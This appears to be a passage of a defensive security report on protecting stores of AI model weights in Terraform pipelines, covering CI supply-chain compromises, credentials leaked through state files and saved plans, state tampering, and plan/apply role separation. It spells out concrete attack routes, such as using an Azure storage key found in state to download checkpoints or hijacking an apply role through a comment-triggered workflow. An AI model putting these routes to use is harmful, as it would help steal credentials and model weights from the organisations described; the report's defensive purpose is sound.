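In November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub accounts to target many build pipelines. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), citing the security software company Aikido, reports that the attacker opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories, beginning on November 10. A program that steals secrets and cloud credentials ran in at least 1,806 of them, or about 3%. A day later, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gave a count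 of 1,835.

The pull requests only tested whether each stolen account could write to the repository, so that share is not the success rate of hostile pull requests. The attacker later pushed the stealer to some of the repositories where the test succeeded. In most of the others, the attacker pushed nothing more or the settings stopped the program from running. SafeDep, another security company, searched only the default branches of public repositories and counted 8,093 that received malicious commits. The campaign did not target Terraform, so Ward's result on five products is better evidence of how exposed a typical plan job is.

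The method would still work on a Terraform pipeline. In 7,309 of the repositories SafeDep counted, the attacker added the stealer to an existing workflow, and if that workflow plans infrastructure, the stealer gets the plan's credentials. The attacker usually reverted the change within minutes and deleted the logs, so often the only trace was a gap in the workflow's run numbers.

*Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the program used cloud credentials to create long-lived AWS keys and rewrite a role's trust policy so that any AWS account could assume the role. On Azure, the program added credentials that let workflows in the compromised repository sign in even after the owner had replaced every token. Changing passwords and keys alone therefore does not lock the attacker out.

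Private repositories aren't necessarily better protected than public ones. GitHub can hold workflows that look malicious until somebody approves them, but Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, reports that the hold doesn't apply to private repositories, where an AI developer would normally keep the configuration of its weight store.

### When a trusted supplier is compromised

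The attacks described so far require an attacker to get a change or a command into the pipeline. A pipeline can also run hostile code when nobody has proposed anything unusual, because a component it already uses has changed.

Coder sells software that gives developers remote workspaces, and it runs a registry of ready-made Terraform modules that customers can use to define them. On August 31, 2026, an attacker used a stolen key for Cloudflare, which handles Coder's web traffic, to redirect part of the registry's traffic to another server. According to Coder (2026), that server delivered altered modules that searched for cloud credentials and sent them to a domain resembling Coder's. eSecurity Planet's *Coder Registry Compromise* (2026) also lists build-system, AI and SSH credentials among the targets.

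The redirection lasted from 07:35 to 21:45 UTC, a little over 14 hours. Customers were at risk if they created a template during that time, or created a workspace with module caching turned off. Coder's own code was never altered, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. An outside incident-response firm later confirmed Coder's account of the scope.

The theft from HashiCorp's build systems on December 5, 2026 could affect many more people. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* reports that two of the company's bot accounts pushed malicious branches to 12 of its GitHub repositories. The branches contained workflows and tests that collect secrets and cloud identity tokens. Credentials left the build environment of at least six repositories, including those for the AWS, Google and Azure providers.

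According to Aikido's analysis, the stolen items appear to include HashiCorp's release keys, credentials for its signing service and a token for the Terraform Registry. An attacker could use these to publish a malicious AWS provider that Terraform would accept as genuine. As of December 7, Aikido had found no malicious code on any default branch or in any release, and HashiCorp did not appear to have published its own account.

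HashiCorp had a similar scare in 2021, when an attacker altered a tool from Codecov, a company that measures how much code a test suite covers. HashiCorp (2021) replaced its release-signing key as a precaution and warned that customers who verify signatures might have to update their process. In March, HashiCorp (2026) moved the expiry date of the key that signs its downloadable programs from April 2026 to March 2030. It is not clear whether the thieves have that key, but if they do, customers can't count on it expiring soon.

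Attackers have already published malicious providers without stealing any keys. In September 2026, Aikido's *Graphalgo Malware Spreads to Terraform and Go* reported malware in Terraform providers that used targeted triggers, so it could stay inactive on all but the intended machines. Running such a provider in a test account first might not expose the malware.

### What the lock file covers

Besides provider versions, the lock file records hashes, which are fingerprints of the downloaded packages. On later runs, init refuses a package that doesn't match. Frank explains that a version number isn't enough because whoever controls a provider can replace the files of an old release and keep the same number. Something similar happened in October 2026 to the command-line tool of the French cloud company OVHcloud. According to *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs,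 2026), a hacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace the release files with a program that steals secrets.

If a team has committed a lock file, its hashes also limit the damage from HashiCorp's stolen keys, because a properly signed replacement for a version the team already uses would still fail the hash check.

The lock file's protection ends when the team upgrades a provider, because init then records the hashes of whatever it downloads. Many teams let a bot propose upgrades, and the bot's pull request starts a plan, which runs the new provider before anyone has looked at it. Init also records the hashes of a provider that isn't yet in the lock file, unless the team runs it in the mode that forbids changes to the file. Even then, the lock file is in the repository, so the author of a pull request can edit it together with the configuration.

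The lock file doesn't cover modules, so it would not have helped Coder's customers. Specifying an exact module version wouldn't have helped either if the attacker's server answered the request for that version. A team that takes a module directly from a Git repository can name a specific commit, which identifies the contents. Copying the module into the team's own repository also works, and it makes every later change visible in review.

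### Scanners in the same job

Many pipelines run a security scanner over the Terraform files before the plan, which puts one more outside program on the runner. In March 2026, attackers took over two such scanners, Trivy and KICS.

Datadog Security Labs dates the Trivy compromise to March 19. The attackers replaced programs and moved version tags, the labels workflows use to request a given release. They moved every tag of the GitHub action that runs Trivy, so pipelines that requested an old version got the new code, which collected credentials from runners. On March 23 they did the same to 35 tags of the KICS action. The Terraform lock file does not prevent this. A workflow that named an action's exact commit instead of a tag would have kept running the old code.

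Microsoft reports that one credential stealer on build runners read the runner's internal environment files, searched the disk for API keys and tokens, and tried to copy every secret in the Kubernetes cluster. A scanner that only reads text files needs none of those things. Running it in a separate job without cloud credentials takes a minute or so of computing time and almost entirely removes this route of attack.

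### Which defenses close which routes

| Defense | Unreviewed pull request | Stolen platform token | Provider or module gone bad | Scanner gone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before plan | Closes it if the reviewer spots the code | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| No credentials for forks | Closes it for forks only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Allow-list and private mirror | Closes most of it | Works only if it covers every run | Closes most of it | No effect |
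| Check before plan | Closes most of it | Works only if it covers every run | Little effect | No effect |
| Scanner in its own job, without credentials | No effect | No effect | No effect | Closes it |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Hinders theft of credentials | Hinders theft of credentials | Hinders theft of credentials | Hinders theft of credentials |

**Approval before plan** means that someone reads the text of a change before any job with credentials processes it. Frank recommends it in addition to the usual approval before apply. The reviewer first reads the change without the plan's list of changes, and must review again after every new commit. This quickly becomes tiresome in a busy repository, but the configuration of a weight store changes rarely, so the burden there is small.

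At this point the reviewer is looking for new providers, data sources that start programs or send requests, changed scripts or module addresses, and any edit to the lock file or the workflow. Judging the infrastructure's design is not part of this review. Frank expects a diligent reviewer to catch most malicious commits. A few malicious lines among hundreds of ordinary ones in a complex provider would be much harder to catch.

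The gate also has to be somewhere the author can't remove it. On GitHub, a team can create an environment with required reviewers in the repository's settings, and configure the cloud's trust relationship to accept only jobs that have passed through that environment. An author who deletes the approval step from the workflow file then gets no credentials. An automated status check is a weaker gate, because the stealer in the November campaign forged passing checks to get around branch protection.

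**Withholding credentials from forks** is GitHub's default, and a team only has to leave it alone. It does nothing about a hijacked employee account.

**Allow-lists and mirrors** give the most protection against malicious providers. Mercari's build process was also affected by the Codecov compromise in 2021, and afterwards its engineers stopped letting the pipeline download providers freely. They review each provider, download it in advance, check it against known hashes and install it in a directory of the container image that runs the jobs. Init then runs with an option that makes it use only that directory. One team manages the list of approved providers in a repository with strict access controls, so a pull request that asks for any other provider fails.

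Such a list should leave out `external` and `http` unless a team needs them. It must also account for settings within approved providers, because the AWS and Kubernetes providers can both start a local program to fetch credentials if the configuration names one. Modules need similar controls, either a private copy or a short list of permitted addresses. The drawback is that every upgrade, including security fixes, waits for the team that keeps the list. In the weeks after the HashiCorp theft, this delay is an advantage, because a company with a mirror can stay on provider versions it approved before December 5.

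**Checks before plan** read the configuration as text and stop the job if they find an unapproved provider or data source. Ward considers this fairly easy because Terraform's language is simple to parse, and suggests a short script or the policy tool Conftest. The check has to cover Terraform's JSON configuration files as well as the usual kind. It also has to cover downloaded modules, which means running it after init or restricting where modules may come from.

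Most policy checks in real pipelines run after the plan, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Mercari converts the finished plan to JSON and tests it with Conftest, so the test covers every module in full. This works for blocking commands that run only at apply, which is what Mercari uses it for, but it would be too late to block a data source that runs during the plan.

McBride recommends using Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy system, to restrict data sources to an approved list, but this has the same weakness. Terraform Cloud evaluates Sentinel policies after the plan finishes, so the policy would block the apply only after the configuration's code had run and taken the credentials. An allow-list belongs in a run task, a Terraform Cloud feature that can call an outside check before the plan. Frank cautions that policies of this kind are guard rails for developers and should not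 count as security mechanisms.

**Restricting outbound traffic** limits the runner to a few destinations, such as the provider mirror, GitHub and the cloud's own interfaces. This requires runners that the company controls. It would have stopped the altered Coder modules from sending credentials to the lookalike domain and blocked connections to the servers that received data in the November campaign.

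But it can't stop code from using the credentials while the plan runs. A plan has to reach the cloud provider's APIs, and a request to change a bucket policy goes to the same address as a request to read one. An attacker's own S3 bucket is also reachable through the ordinary S3 address, unless the company's network rules allow only its own buckets. Code can leak small secrets even without a network connection, because many pipelines post the plan's output as a comment on the pull request. In Frank's demonstration, the result of a command appeared in the plan's output.

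## What the state file reveals and what editing it allows

Terraform needs the state file to make a plan, so a hostile program in the plan job can read it too. Anyone with access to the storage where the team keeps the file can also read it, without using the pipeline. For some kinds of cloud storage, the file includes a working credential for the data. Someone who can edit the file can also change what the next apply does, without proposing any change to the configuration.

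### Why Terraform records so much

An engineer gives each block in the configuration a label, such as "checkpoints", that AWS does not use. The state file links that label to a real bucket. If an engineer later deletes the block, Terraform uses the state file to identify the bucket it must now delete.

Fee explains in *Secrets in Terraform State* (2026) that Terraform also writes every attribute of every resource, including database passwords, to state so that it can work out the changes in the next plan. Fee works for Scalr, which sells a platform for running Terraform.

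The resulting record for the checkpoint bucket on AWS would help an attacker but does not itself grant access. It holds the bucket's name, the account number and the full text of the bucket and key policies, which name the roles that can read and decrypt. An attacker would learn from these policies that the evaluation role is the one worth taking over. The record contains no weights, and it contains no encryption key because KMS does not release the key material it generates.

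Credentials get into state in other ways. Some cloud services create a key along with the resource, and the provider records it in state. Teams also use Terraform to create logins for programs, or to fetch a password from a secrets manager through a data source, which copies the password into state. Google Cloud lists resources that store secret values in state as plaintext, including one that creates private keys, which a team might use to log in to training machines.

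### Where teams keep state and who can read it

By default, Terraform writes state to an unencrypted text file in the working directory. Teams that share a configuration usually move the state to a remote backend. Terraform then holds the state only in memory while it runs, according to HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration*.

Pipelines on AWS usually keep each state as a single file in an S3 bucket. According to HashiCorp, a run needs `s3:ListBucket` on the bucket, and `s3:GetObject` and `s3:PutObject` on the file. S3 can't grant access to part of a file, so a role that needs one line of the state can read all of it.

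A Terraform configuration can look up values from another system's state through a data source called `terraform_remote_state`. The data source returns only the outputs the other team chose to publish, such as a network's identifier, but the job that runs it has to download the whole state file. If a website's pipeline looks up one harmless value in the weight store's state, it can also read everything else in that state.

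Google Cloud's *Best practices for security* allows only the build system and highly privileged administrators to access the state bucket. AWS's *Backend best practices* recommends read-only access to production state for most users, and reserves changes for the pipeline and emergency roles. Google's rule is better for a weight store, because AWS's rule protects the infrastructure from unwanted changes but lets most users read any credential in the state file.

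Broad read permissions can defeat either rule. The ReadOnlyAccess policy that the role vending machine attaches to its roles includes permission to read files in any bucket in the account, so all those roles can read the state unless something else blocks them. Encrypting the state bucket with a customer managed key blocks them because ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include `kms:Decrypt`. S3's default encryption doesn't block them.

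HashiCorp also describes keeping the state bucket in an administrative account separate from the infrastructure that Terraform manages. An intruder who takes over a training machine then finds no state bucket in that machine's account.

### What the sensitive flag hides

An engineer can mark a variable or an output as sensitive, and a provider's developers can do the same for an attribute. Terraform then prints "(sensitive value)" instead of the real value. This is worth doing because the plan's output often ends up on the pull request.

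HashiCorp's *Handling sensitive values in state* tells provider developers that the flag "will not encrypt or obscure the value in the state". Anyone with the file can read the value, and Terraform prints it in full when a user asks for outputs in JSON or raw form.

Users have complained about secrets in the state file since at least 2016. That year, a user managing AWS accounts with Terraform reported on its mailing list, in *Resource "aws_iam_access_key" stores access & secret key in .tfstate*, that the file contained the secret keys. The user worked around this by deleting them by hand. Terraform had no built-in way to keep such a value out of state until version 1.10, in November 2024.

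### Saved plans and old versions

A saved plan includes a copy of the state, so it needs the same protection as the state file, but it often gets less. Fee describes a common arrangement in which the pipeline uploads the plan as an artifact, a file that one job saves for another, and applies it after someone approves. On GitHub, anyone who can read a repository can usually download its artifacts, which are kept for 90 days by default. A team can therefore restrict access to its state bucket and still expose the same secrets to every engineer through the build system.

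The plan file may also hold the credentials for the state bucket. HashiCorp warns that Terraform saves them in plan files and in a subdirectory of the working directory if a team writes them into the backend configuration or passes them on the command line. Supplying them through environment variables avoids this. This matters most for pipelines that archive the whole working directory between plan and apply.

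Old versions of the state are easy to forget. HashiCorp strongly recommends turning on versioning for the state bucket so that a team can recover from an accidental deletion. S3 then keeps every earlier copy until somebody deletes it or sets a rule to delete it, so a password that a team removes from its configuration today is still in last month's copy.

### Attributes that lead toward weights

The providers' reference pages name many of the attributes that hold credentials. OpenFabr, which republishes such pages, lists a storage account's primary and secondary access keys and its connection string among the values the Azure provider exports. The entry for AWS access keys has a warning that the secret "will be written to the state file". Pulumi's Google Cloud package, which carries over warnings from Terraform's provider, has the same warning for service account keys in its October 2026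 release (Pulumi, 2026).

| Value in state | How it gets there | What it opens | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure storage account key | Azure creates two with each account, and the provider records both | Everything in the storage account | No, it works until someone regenerates it |
| Google service account key | A team creates one with Terraform | Whatever the service account can reach | Not by default |
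| AWS access key | A team creates one for an IAM user with Terraform | Whatever the user can reach; weights also need `kms:Decrypt` | No, it works until someone disables it |
| Azure Kubernetes administrator login | The provider records it if the cluster allows local accounts | The cluster, including programs that read weights | Yes, but its certificate can last two years |
| Imported KMS key material | A team supplies its own key through Terraform | Little on its own | Optional in KMS; the copy in state stays |

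The Azure storage account key is the most serious of these because it is saved in state automatically and gives direct access to files. The Google and AWS keys appear only if a team creates them, and a team can avoid those keys by using the short-lived credentials that GitHub and the cloud companies already support.

The Kubernetes login gives less direct access to the checkpoints. Kubernetes runs programs in containers across many machines, and AI developers often use it for training and evaluation. A cluster administrator can read the checkpoints without using any storage credential by starting a program with the same cloud identity as an evaluation job.

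Imported key material is probably the least useful to a thief, though it looks the most alarming. Some companies generate their own encryption key and import it into KMS so that they have a copy. A thief who finds that key in the state file can't use it to decrypt the bucket's files, because S3 does not return files in encrypted form. The leak would be serious if the company had also used the key to encrypt copies of the weights elsewhere.

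### From a storage account key to a readable checkpoint

Suppose the training team keeps its checkpoints on Azure. An engineer's configuration creates a storage account and a container, Azure's equivalent of a bucket, inside it. Although the configuration never references an access key, the provider records the account's two keys in state after the apply.

An attacker might get a copy of the state from a hostile provider in a plan job, a saved plan in the build system, or an old version that a contractor can still read. The record that holds the keys also holds the storage account's name and web address, so the attacker knows where to use the keys.

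The attacker asks Azure for a list of the files and then for the latest checkpoint, signing each request with the key. Azure checks the signature but not the sender's identity. According to Microsoft's *Understand storage account keys*, these keys "allow access to everything in the account", so the attacker gets in regardless of which people and programs the team admitted to the container. The logs show that someone used an account key, but not who.

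Encryption doesn't stop this attack. Azure decrypts the file before sending it, even if the team uses a customer-managed key, because the storage account uses its own identity to access that key. On AWS, a thief with a stolen bucket credential would also need permission to use the KMS key.

If a team turns off `shared_access_key_enabled`, which is on by default, the keys stay in the state file but stop working. According to OpenFabr's copy of the provider reference, Azure then accepts only requests it can authorize through its identity service, Entra ID (formerly Azure AD). It also refuses shared access signatures, which are links that give access to files for a limited time.

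To turn off account key access, the team also has to switch the Terraform provider to Entra ID, because Terraform uses the account key to create containers. Some Azure storage services don't support Entra ID. The Contributor role can turn key access back on, so a rule set above the account has to keep it off.

Blocking public network access to the storage account stops an attacker on an outside machine, but not a hostile program on a runner inside the company's network, which can read the key from state and use it.

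State files on Azure can be exposed in the same way, because teams often keep them in a storage account. The Terraform 1.9 documentation for HashiCorp's *azurerm* backend listed an access key as the default way to log in to that account. Anyone who finds that key can read and change every state file in the account.

### SCARLETEEL

In February 2023, the security company Sysdig published its investigation of an intrusion at one of its customers, which it named SCARLETEEL. In *SCARLETEEL*, Pellitteri (2023) describes how the attacker broke into a container through a service exposed to the internet, started a cryptocurrency miner, and collected the temporary AWS credentials of the underlying machine. The mining may have been the original goal or a distraction.

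Those credentials belonged to a role that should have been able to read only one bucket, but a mistake in its permissions let it read everything in the account. The attacker downloaded the company's proprietary software from its Lambda functions and went through more than a terabyte of data in S3, including customer scripts and log files. The attacker also used another stolen credential to turn off some of the account's CloudTrail logging.

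One of the buckets held a Terraform state file with the access key and secret key of an IAM user in a second AWS account. The attacker tried these credentials, but the user's permissions were so narrow that AWS denied every request except one that returns the caller's identity, which AWS always allows.

Putting the weight store in a separate account would not have been enough in a case like this, because the state file in the first account held a login for the second. The login's limited permissions protected the customer. Sysdig couldn't tell which files the attacker had opened, because the customer had not turned on logging of individual S3 downloads. This logging costs very little for a state bucket, since the files are small and few programs use them.

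The intruder in SCARLETEEL wanted software, and Sysdig does not mention model weights. *Compromising a multi-cloud environment from a single exposed secret* (Durbin and Heselton, 2026), written for Pen Test Partners, describes a more recent compromise that went further. A misconfigured S3 bucket exposed state files containing live credentials, which gave access to a private GitHub repository. Secrets in the repository gave privileged access to Azure, where a secrets store held administrator credentials for a separate AWS account. The company had not connected these platforms, but each one stored a login for the next.

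### How edited state changes the next apply

Editing a setting in the state file usually achieves little, because Terraform checks the real settings before each plan and corrects any false entries. Terraform 1.17, which HashiCorp released in October 2026, weakens this check slightly with an option that refreshes only the resources with proposed changes (Releasebot, *Terraform Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). With that option on, a plan could miss a bucket policy that someone has changed by hand, because the recorded policy still matches the configuration.

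Changing which resources the state lists, or which real objects they refer to, has much more effect. If someone adds a record for a resource that isn't in the configuration, Terraform treats its block as deleted and plans to destroy the resource. If someone removes a record, Terraform plans to create a resource that already exists.

An attacker could also point a record at a different object. Suppose the configuration attaches a policy to the website's bucket, and someone edits the state so that the record refers to the checkpoint bucket instead. Terraform would plan to move the policy back, which means deleting the checkpoint bucket's own policy, including any deny rules, and creating the website's policy on the website's bucket. This works only if the deployment role has rights over both buckets.

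Each record also names the provider that manages the resource, and init installs the providers that the state requires as well as those in the configuration. Someone who can write to the state can therefore get a new program onto the runner, where it runs during the plan. Checking only the configuration files would miss it. A private mirror of approved providers would block it, as would running init in the mode that forbids changes to the lock file.

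Plerion's *Hacking Terraform State for Privilege Escalation* argues that control of the state file gives an attacker control of the infrastructure. That is roughly right, although the attacker can do only what the job's credentials allow, which may include full control of a weight store.

Reviewing the configuration doesn't catch this kind of attack, because the change never appears in a pull request. The plan shows any deletion or replacement, so an engineer who reads it may notice a change to the checkpoint bucket in a run meant to update the website. But nobody sees the plan if the pipeline applies changes automatically, and a hostile provider has already run by the time the plan appears.

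### Locking and write access

If two jobs apply changes at the same time, they can overwrite each other's state. Terraform prevents this with a lock, which it takes for plans as well as applies. On S3, locking is off by default. When the team enables it, Terraform creates a lock file beside the state file and deletes it when the operation ends, so it needs `s3:GetObject`, `s3:PutObject` and `s3:DeleteObject` on the lock file.

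A job that only plans needs write access to the lock file but not to the state file. The lock file has the same name as the state file plus `.tflock`, so a policy that allows writes to everything beginning with the state file's name also allows changes to the state. An older arrangement avoided this problem by keeping the lock in a separate database table, but HashiCorp has deprecated it.

On Azure, read and write permissions on the state file are harder to separate. Terraform locks the file with a lease, a temporary claim on it, and Azure requires write permission to take one. A team that wants a planning job that can't change the state therefore has to run its plans without a lock. Such a plan might be wrong if it reads the state during someone else's apply, but this matters little if nobody will apply the plan.

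In November 2025, HashiCorp disclosed a flaw in Terraform Enterprise, the version of its hosted service that customers run themselves. *HCSEC-2025-34* (2025) explains that the product has separate permissions for locking a workspace, reading its state and writing its state. A user who could lock the workspace and read its state could also save a new version of the state without the write permission. Some users had the locking permission without being granted it directly, because it comes with the right to manage all workspaces or all projects.

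The new state could change infrastructure at the next apply if somebody approved the plan or the workspace applied changes automatically. HashiCorp noted that the plan output correctly showed every infrastructure operation and that earlier state versions remained intact, so a team could roll back to them. An outside party reported the flaw, and versions 1.1.1 and 1.0.3 fix it.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 4.3 out of 10, or medium, in *CVE-2025-13432* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose assessment GCVE reproduces, recorded no known exploitation. The score seems fair for a typical customer, whose engineers read the plan before approving it, but it is too low for a workspace that manages a weight store and applies changes automatically. An assessor who finds an unpatched installation should assume that anyone who could lock and read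 that workspace could also write to its state.

### Keeping secrets out of state

Two additions to Terraform let a team use a secret without storing it. Version 1.10 introduced ephemeral values, which exist only while Terraform is running. For example, an ephemeral resource can fetch a password from a secrets manager, or a short-lived token that another provider uses to log in. Terraform leaves both out of the state and the saved plan. A data source that fetched the same password would store it.

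At first, a team could pass ephemeral values only to temporary things, such as a provider's login settings. Terraform 1.11, released in February 2025, added write-only arguments, which let ordinary resources accept ephemeral values. The provider uses such a value to set, say, a database password, and Terraform then discards it. Terraform can't detect whether the value has changed, so the engineer raises a version number in the configuration to make the provider send the new one.

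Both features depend on provider support, which Fee describes as "opt-in and still spreading". HashiCorp's *List of Ephemeral Resources released by Top Terraform Providers* tracks what is available. OpenTofu added both features in version 1.11, in December 2025. Current releases, which in November 2026 were Terraform 1.17.2 and OpenTofu 1.13.9, include them.

Write-only arguments do little to protect the credentials that matter most here, because they cover secrets that a team sends to the cloud. The cloud itself usually creates Azure storage account keys, AWS access keys and Google service account keys, and the provider then records them in the state file. Of the secrets in the table above, only imported key material could suit a write-only argument, and only if the AWS provider offers one for it.

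Ephemeral resources can also make a plan job more dangerous. HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* explains that they run during both plan and apply, unless they depend on something Terraform won't know until the apply. The plan job therefore needs permission to fetch the secret, and a hostile program in that job can fetch it too. If only the apply uses the secret, an ephemeral resource hides it from people who can read the state but exposes it to everyone who can start a plan.

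Terraform 1.16, released in August 2026, added a way to keep ephemeral values between plan and apply. A team should find out where Terraform stores these values between the two stages before using them for anything that gives access to model weights.

### Encrypting the whole file

OpenTofu 1.7, released in April 2024, added encryption of the entire state and of saved plans, using a passphrase or a key from a service such as AWS KMS. OpenTofu encrypts the state file before sending it to the backend, so someone who copies it from the bucket can't read it without the key. Once a team turns encryption on, OpenTofu will not read an unencrypted state.

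The open-source version of Terraform has no equivalent and relies on the backend to encrypt the file. The backend decrypts it for anyone with permission to download it. Some provider developers once encrypted individual values, but HashiCorp discourages this because backends now encrypt the whole file. Backend encryption protects against someone who steals a disk from a data center, but not against a role with excessive read access.

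OpenTofu's encryption also guards against some editing. The method in Fee's example, AES-GCM, detects changes, so someone who can write to the bucket but doesn't have the key can't produce a new file that OpenTofu will accept. They could still restore an older encrypted version, which might leave OpenTofu with a badly outdated record of the infrastructure.

Encryption doesn't protect the state from a hostile program in the pipeline, because every job that makes a plan needs the key. It also stops hosted platforms from reading the state, which breaks features that depend on it. For this reason, Fee advises Scalr's customers against adding OpenTofu's encryption by default. For a weight store, losing a resource browser seems a minor drawback.

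### Separate state for each system

Moving the weight store into a separate state file that only its own pipeline can read lets fewer people and programs see the file's contents. It also limits the effects of a bad edit to one system. This works with any version of Terraform and needs no support from providers.

Terraform workspaces let one configuration manage several environments but provide limited separation between them. The permissions that HashiCorp lists for workspaces on S3 include reading and writing the state of all the configuration's workspaces. If development and production are two workspaces that share one role, the development pipeline can rewrite the production state. AWS recommends a separate backend for each environment.

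The weight store's team can also publish the few outputs other teams need, such as the bucket's name, in a separate location with its own permissions, so that those teams don't have to read the store's state.

### Rotating what state already holds

None of these changes removes secrets from earlier versions of the state file. Fee points out that when a team moves a password to a write-only argument, the old value stays in those versions and the password still works until somebody replaces it. The team has to replace every credential it finds and set the bucket to delete old versions. Moving to a new state bucket also leaves the copies in the old one.

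In *Protecting sensitive data in the Terraform state file*, AWS advises rotating a secret immediately after Terraform first handles it. A secrets manager can then change the password without Terraform, so the copy in the state file is out of date from the start.

This doesn't work for an Azure storage account key. If a team regenerates the keys, the provider reads the new ones at its next refresh, and the next apply saves them to state. Rotation invalidates any copies an attacker already has, but anyone who can still read the state can soon get the new key. Turning off key access solves the problem for as long as it stays off.

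Keys that Terraform creates have a similar weakness. Pulumi's documentation shows how to replace a Google service account key every 30 days, which requires the pipeline to run regularly. Each new key is also stored in state, so replacement only shortens the life of a stolen copy to 30 days, which is plenty of time to download a model.

| Remedy | Someone who reads the current state | Someone who reads old versions | Someone who edits state | Hostile code in a plan job |
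|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral values | Hides secrets that Terraform fetches this way | No effect | No effect | Can give it the secret |
| Write-only arguments | Hides secrets the team supplies, but not keys the cloud returns | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| OpenTofu encryption | Hides everything from readers without the key | Protects only versions saved after the team turns it on | Blocks forged files, but not a return to an old one | No effect |
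| Separate state | Reduces who can read it | Protects only versions saved in the new location | Confines the damage to one system | Helps if the roles are separate too |
| Rotation | Invalidates stolen copies, but Terraform may record the new key | Makes recorded secrets useless | No effect | No effect |

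## Separate roles for plan and apply

A hostile program in a plan job can use every credential the job holds, so many teams give plans a weaker role than applies. Pull request jobs get the plan role, which can read resources but not change them. Only jobs on the protected branch can get the apply role, which makes the changes. This design is easy to set up, and several vendors build it into their products. It sharply limits what an unreviewed change can do to infrastructure, but it does less to protect model weights, because stealing them only requires read access.

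### How the trust rule separates the roles

The workflow file specifies which role a job requests, and anyone who opens a pull request can edit that file. The separation therefore depends on each role's trust policy in the cloud, which they can't edit.

The subject of GitHub's identity token contains the repository name, followed by the branch, the GitHub environment, or a marker showing that a pull request started the job. AWS compares the subject with the pattern in the requested role's trust policy and returns credentials only if they match. A pull request author who edits the workflow to request the apply role gets an error.

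Gruntwork, which sells tools for running Terraform at scale, sets up both roles when a customer installs its pipeline product. *Updating Plan and Apply Roles* explains that the plan role's pattern matches any branch of the repository, while the apply role's pattern matches only the deploy branch. On Azure, the product creates two application identities with equivalent rules. *Deploy IAM Roles*, from the consultancy Cloud Posse, describes a similar setup in which every account gets a "planner" role and a "terraform" role for GitHub Actions, and engineers get separate plan and apply permissions for their own logins.

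Atmos Pro, a deployment service from Cloud Posse, ties the apply role to a GitHub environment such as "production" instead of a branch. Atmos Pro's guide *AWS* also offers small teams a simpler setup, in which one role with AdministratorAccess runs both plan and apply. The guide warns that this role's default trust rule accepts any workflow run from the repository, so a pull request can get the same role as a production deployment.

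HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, issues its own tokens. According to HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider*, each token's subject names the organization, project, workspace and run phase (plan or apply). The customer creates a role for each phase and enters both in the workspace's settings. AWS checks that an apply is running but not which branch it came from; the workspace's settings control that.

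### Gaps in the rule

If the plan role's setting is blank, HCP Terraform uses a general run role for plans. A team that creates a plan role but forgets to enter it may keep planning with full permissions without seeing an error. Limiting the powerful role's trust policy to the apply phase prevents this, because a plan that requests the role then fails.

Wildcards in a trust policy cause a similar problem. An example policy that AWS published for HCP Terraform checks the phase but accepts any project and any workspace in the organization. If the weight store's apply role used that policy, someone who controls a sandbox workspace could run an apply there with the role. The role's trust policy should name the weight store's workspace.

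AWS can't check whether a GitHub branch requires review. Atmos Pro lists a pattern that accepts every branch whose name begins with `release/`, which is safe only if GitHub's branch protection covers the same names. A rule can instead require a GitHub environment, but the token names whichever environment the job requests, and anyone who opens a pull request can add that request to the workflow. The team therefore has to restrict the environment itself, with required reviewers or a list of permitted branches.

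A plan triggered by a pull request comment can bypass a trust rule based on the branch. GitHub runs comment-triggered workflows in the context of the default branch, so the job's token lists that branch even if the job then checks out and plans the pull request's code. If the apply role trusts the default branch, malicious code in the pull request can assume that role during the plan. Requiring a protected environment is safer because the comment job doesn't run in that environment, so its token doesn't list it.

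Published examples can also lead teams to give both stages one role. In *Deploy Terraform to AWS with GitHub Actions authenticated with OpenID Connect*, Hercz creates a role with AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, lets every branch assume it, and uses it for both plan and apply. An apply that creates anything would fail with that policy. A reader who copies the example will probably add write permissions until the apply works, and every branch will then have them.

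The tokens must also name the correct run phase. HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform Dynamic Credentials failure to assume role based on run phase* (2024) describes a fault that the company fixed in September 2024. HCP Terraform had put the wrong run phase in its tokens, so customers' jobs could not assume their roles. If a plan's token had named the apply phase, hostile code in the plan could have requested the apply role.

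Finally, the pipeline often manages its own roles. In Gruntwork's design, the permissions of both roles sit in files in the same repository, and the pipeline applies any change to them after a merge. This is convenient and lets reviewers see each change, but it also lets the apply role expand the plan role's permissions. A few new lines in a policy file could let the plan job on every later pull request read the weights.

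### The case for the split

The strongest argument for separate plan and apply roles is that unreviewed code can't change anything. Terragrunt's *How does Pipelines ensure least privilege access?* describes giving each environment its own pair of identities, one that can read while a pull request is open and one that can write when the team merges it. A pull request against the development environment then can't access production.

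If plan and apply had used separate roles, the hostile plan in Ward's test on Terraform Cloud would have held only the plan role. With only that role, the stealer in the November 2026 campaign could not have created long-lived keys or rewritten a trust policy, and the attacker's access would have ended when the session expired, usually after an hour.

The split also catches honest mistakes. If somebody puts an apply command in the wrong job, the command fails.

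Atmos Pro says its planner role can accept any branch because "it's read-only, so it's safe for any PR". This is a fair claim about a typical account, where the main worry is that a stranger's code will delete a database or create an administrator. GitHub also withholds identity tokens from forks by default, so the pull requests that can use the role come from employees or from people who have taken over an employee's account.

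Read access to a weight store is enough to steal a model. Temporary keys don't prevent this, because an attacker can use them before they expire. The Pen Test Partners testers used copied temporary keys on their own machine, although AWS's *Security best practices* claims that such keys "cannot be leaked because they expire automatically". A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a machine can copy in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, well within a one-hour session.

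### What "read-only" includes in each cloud

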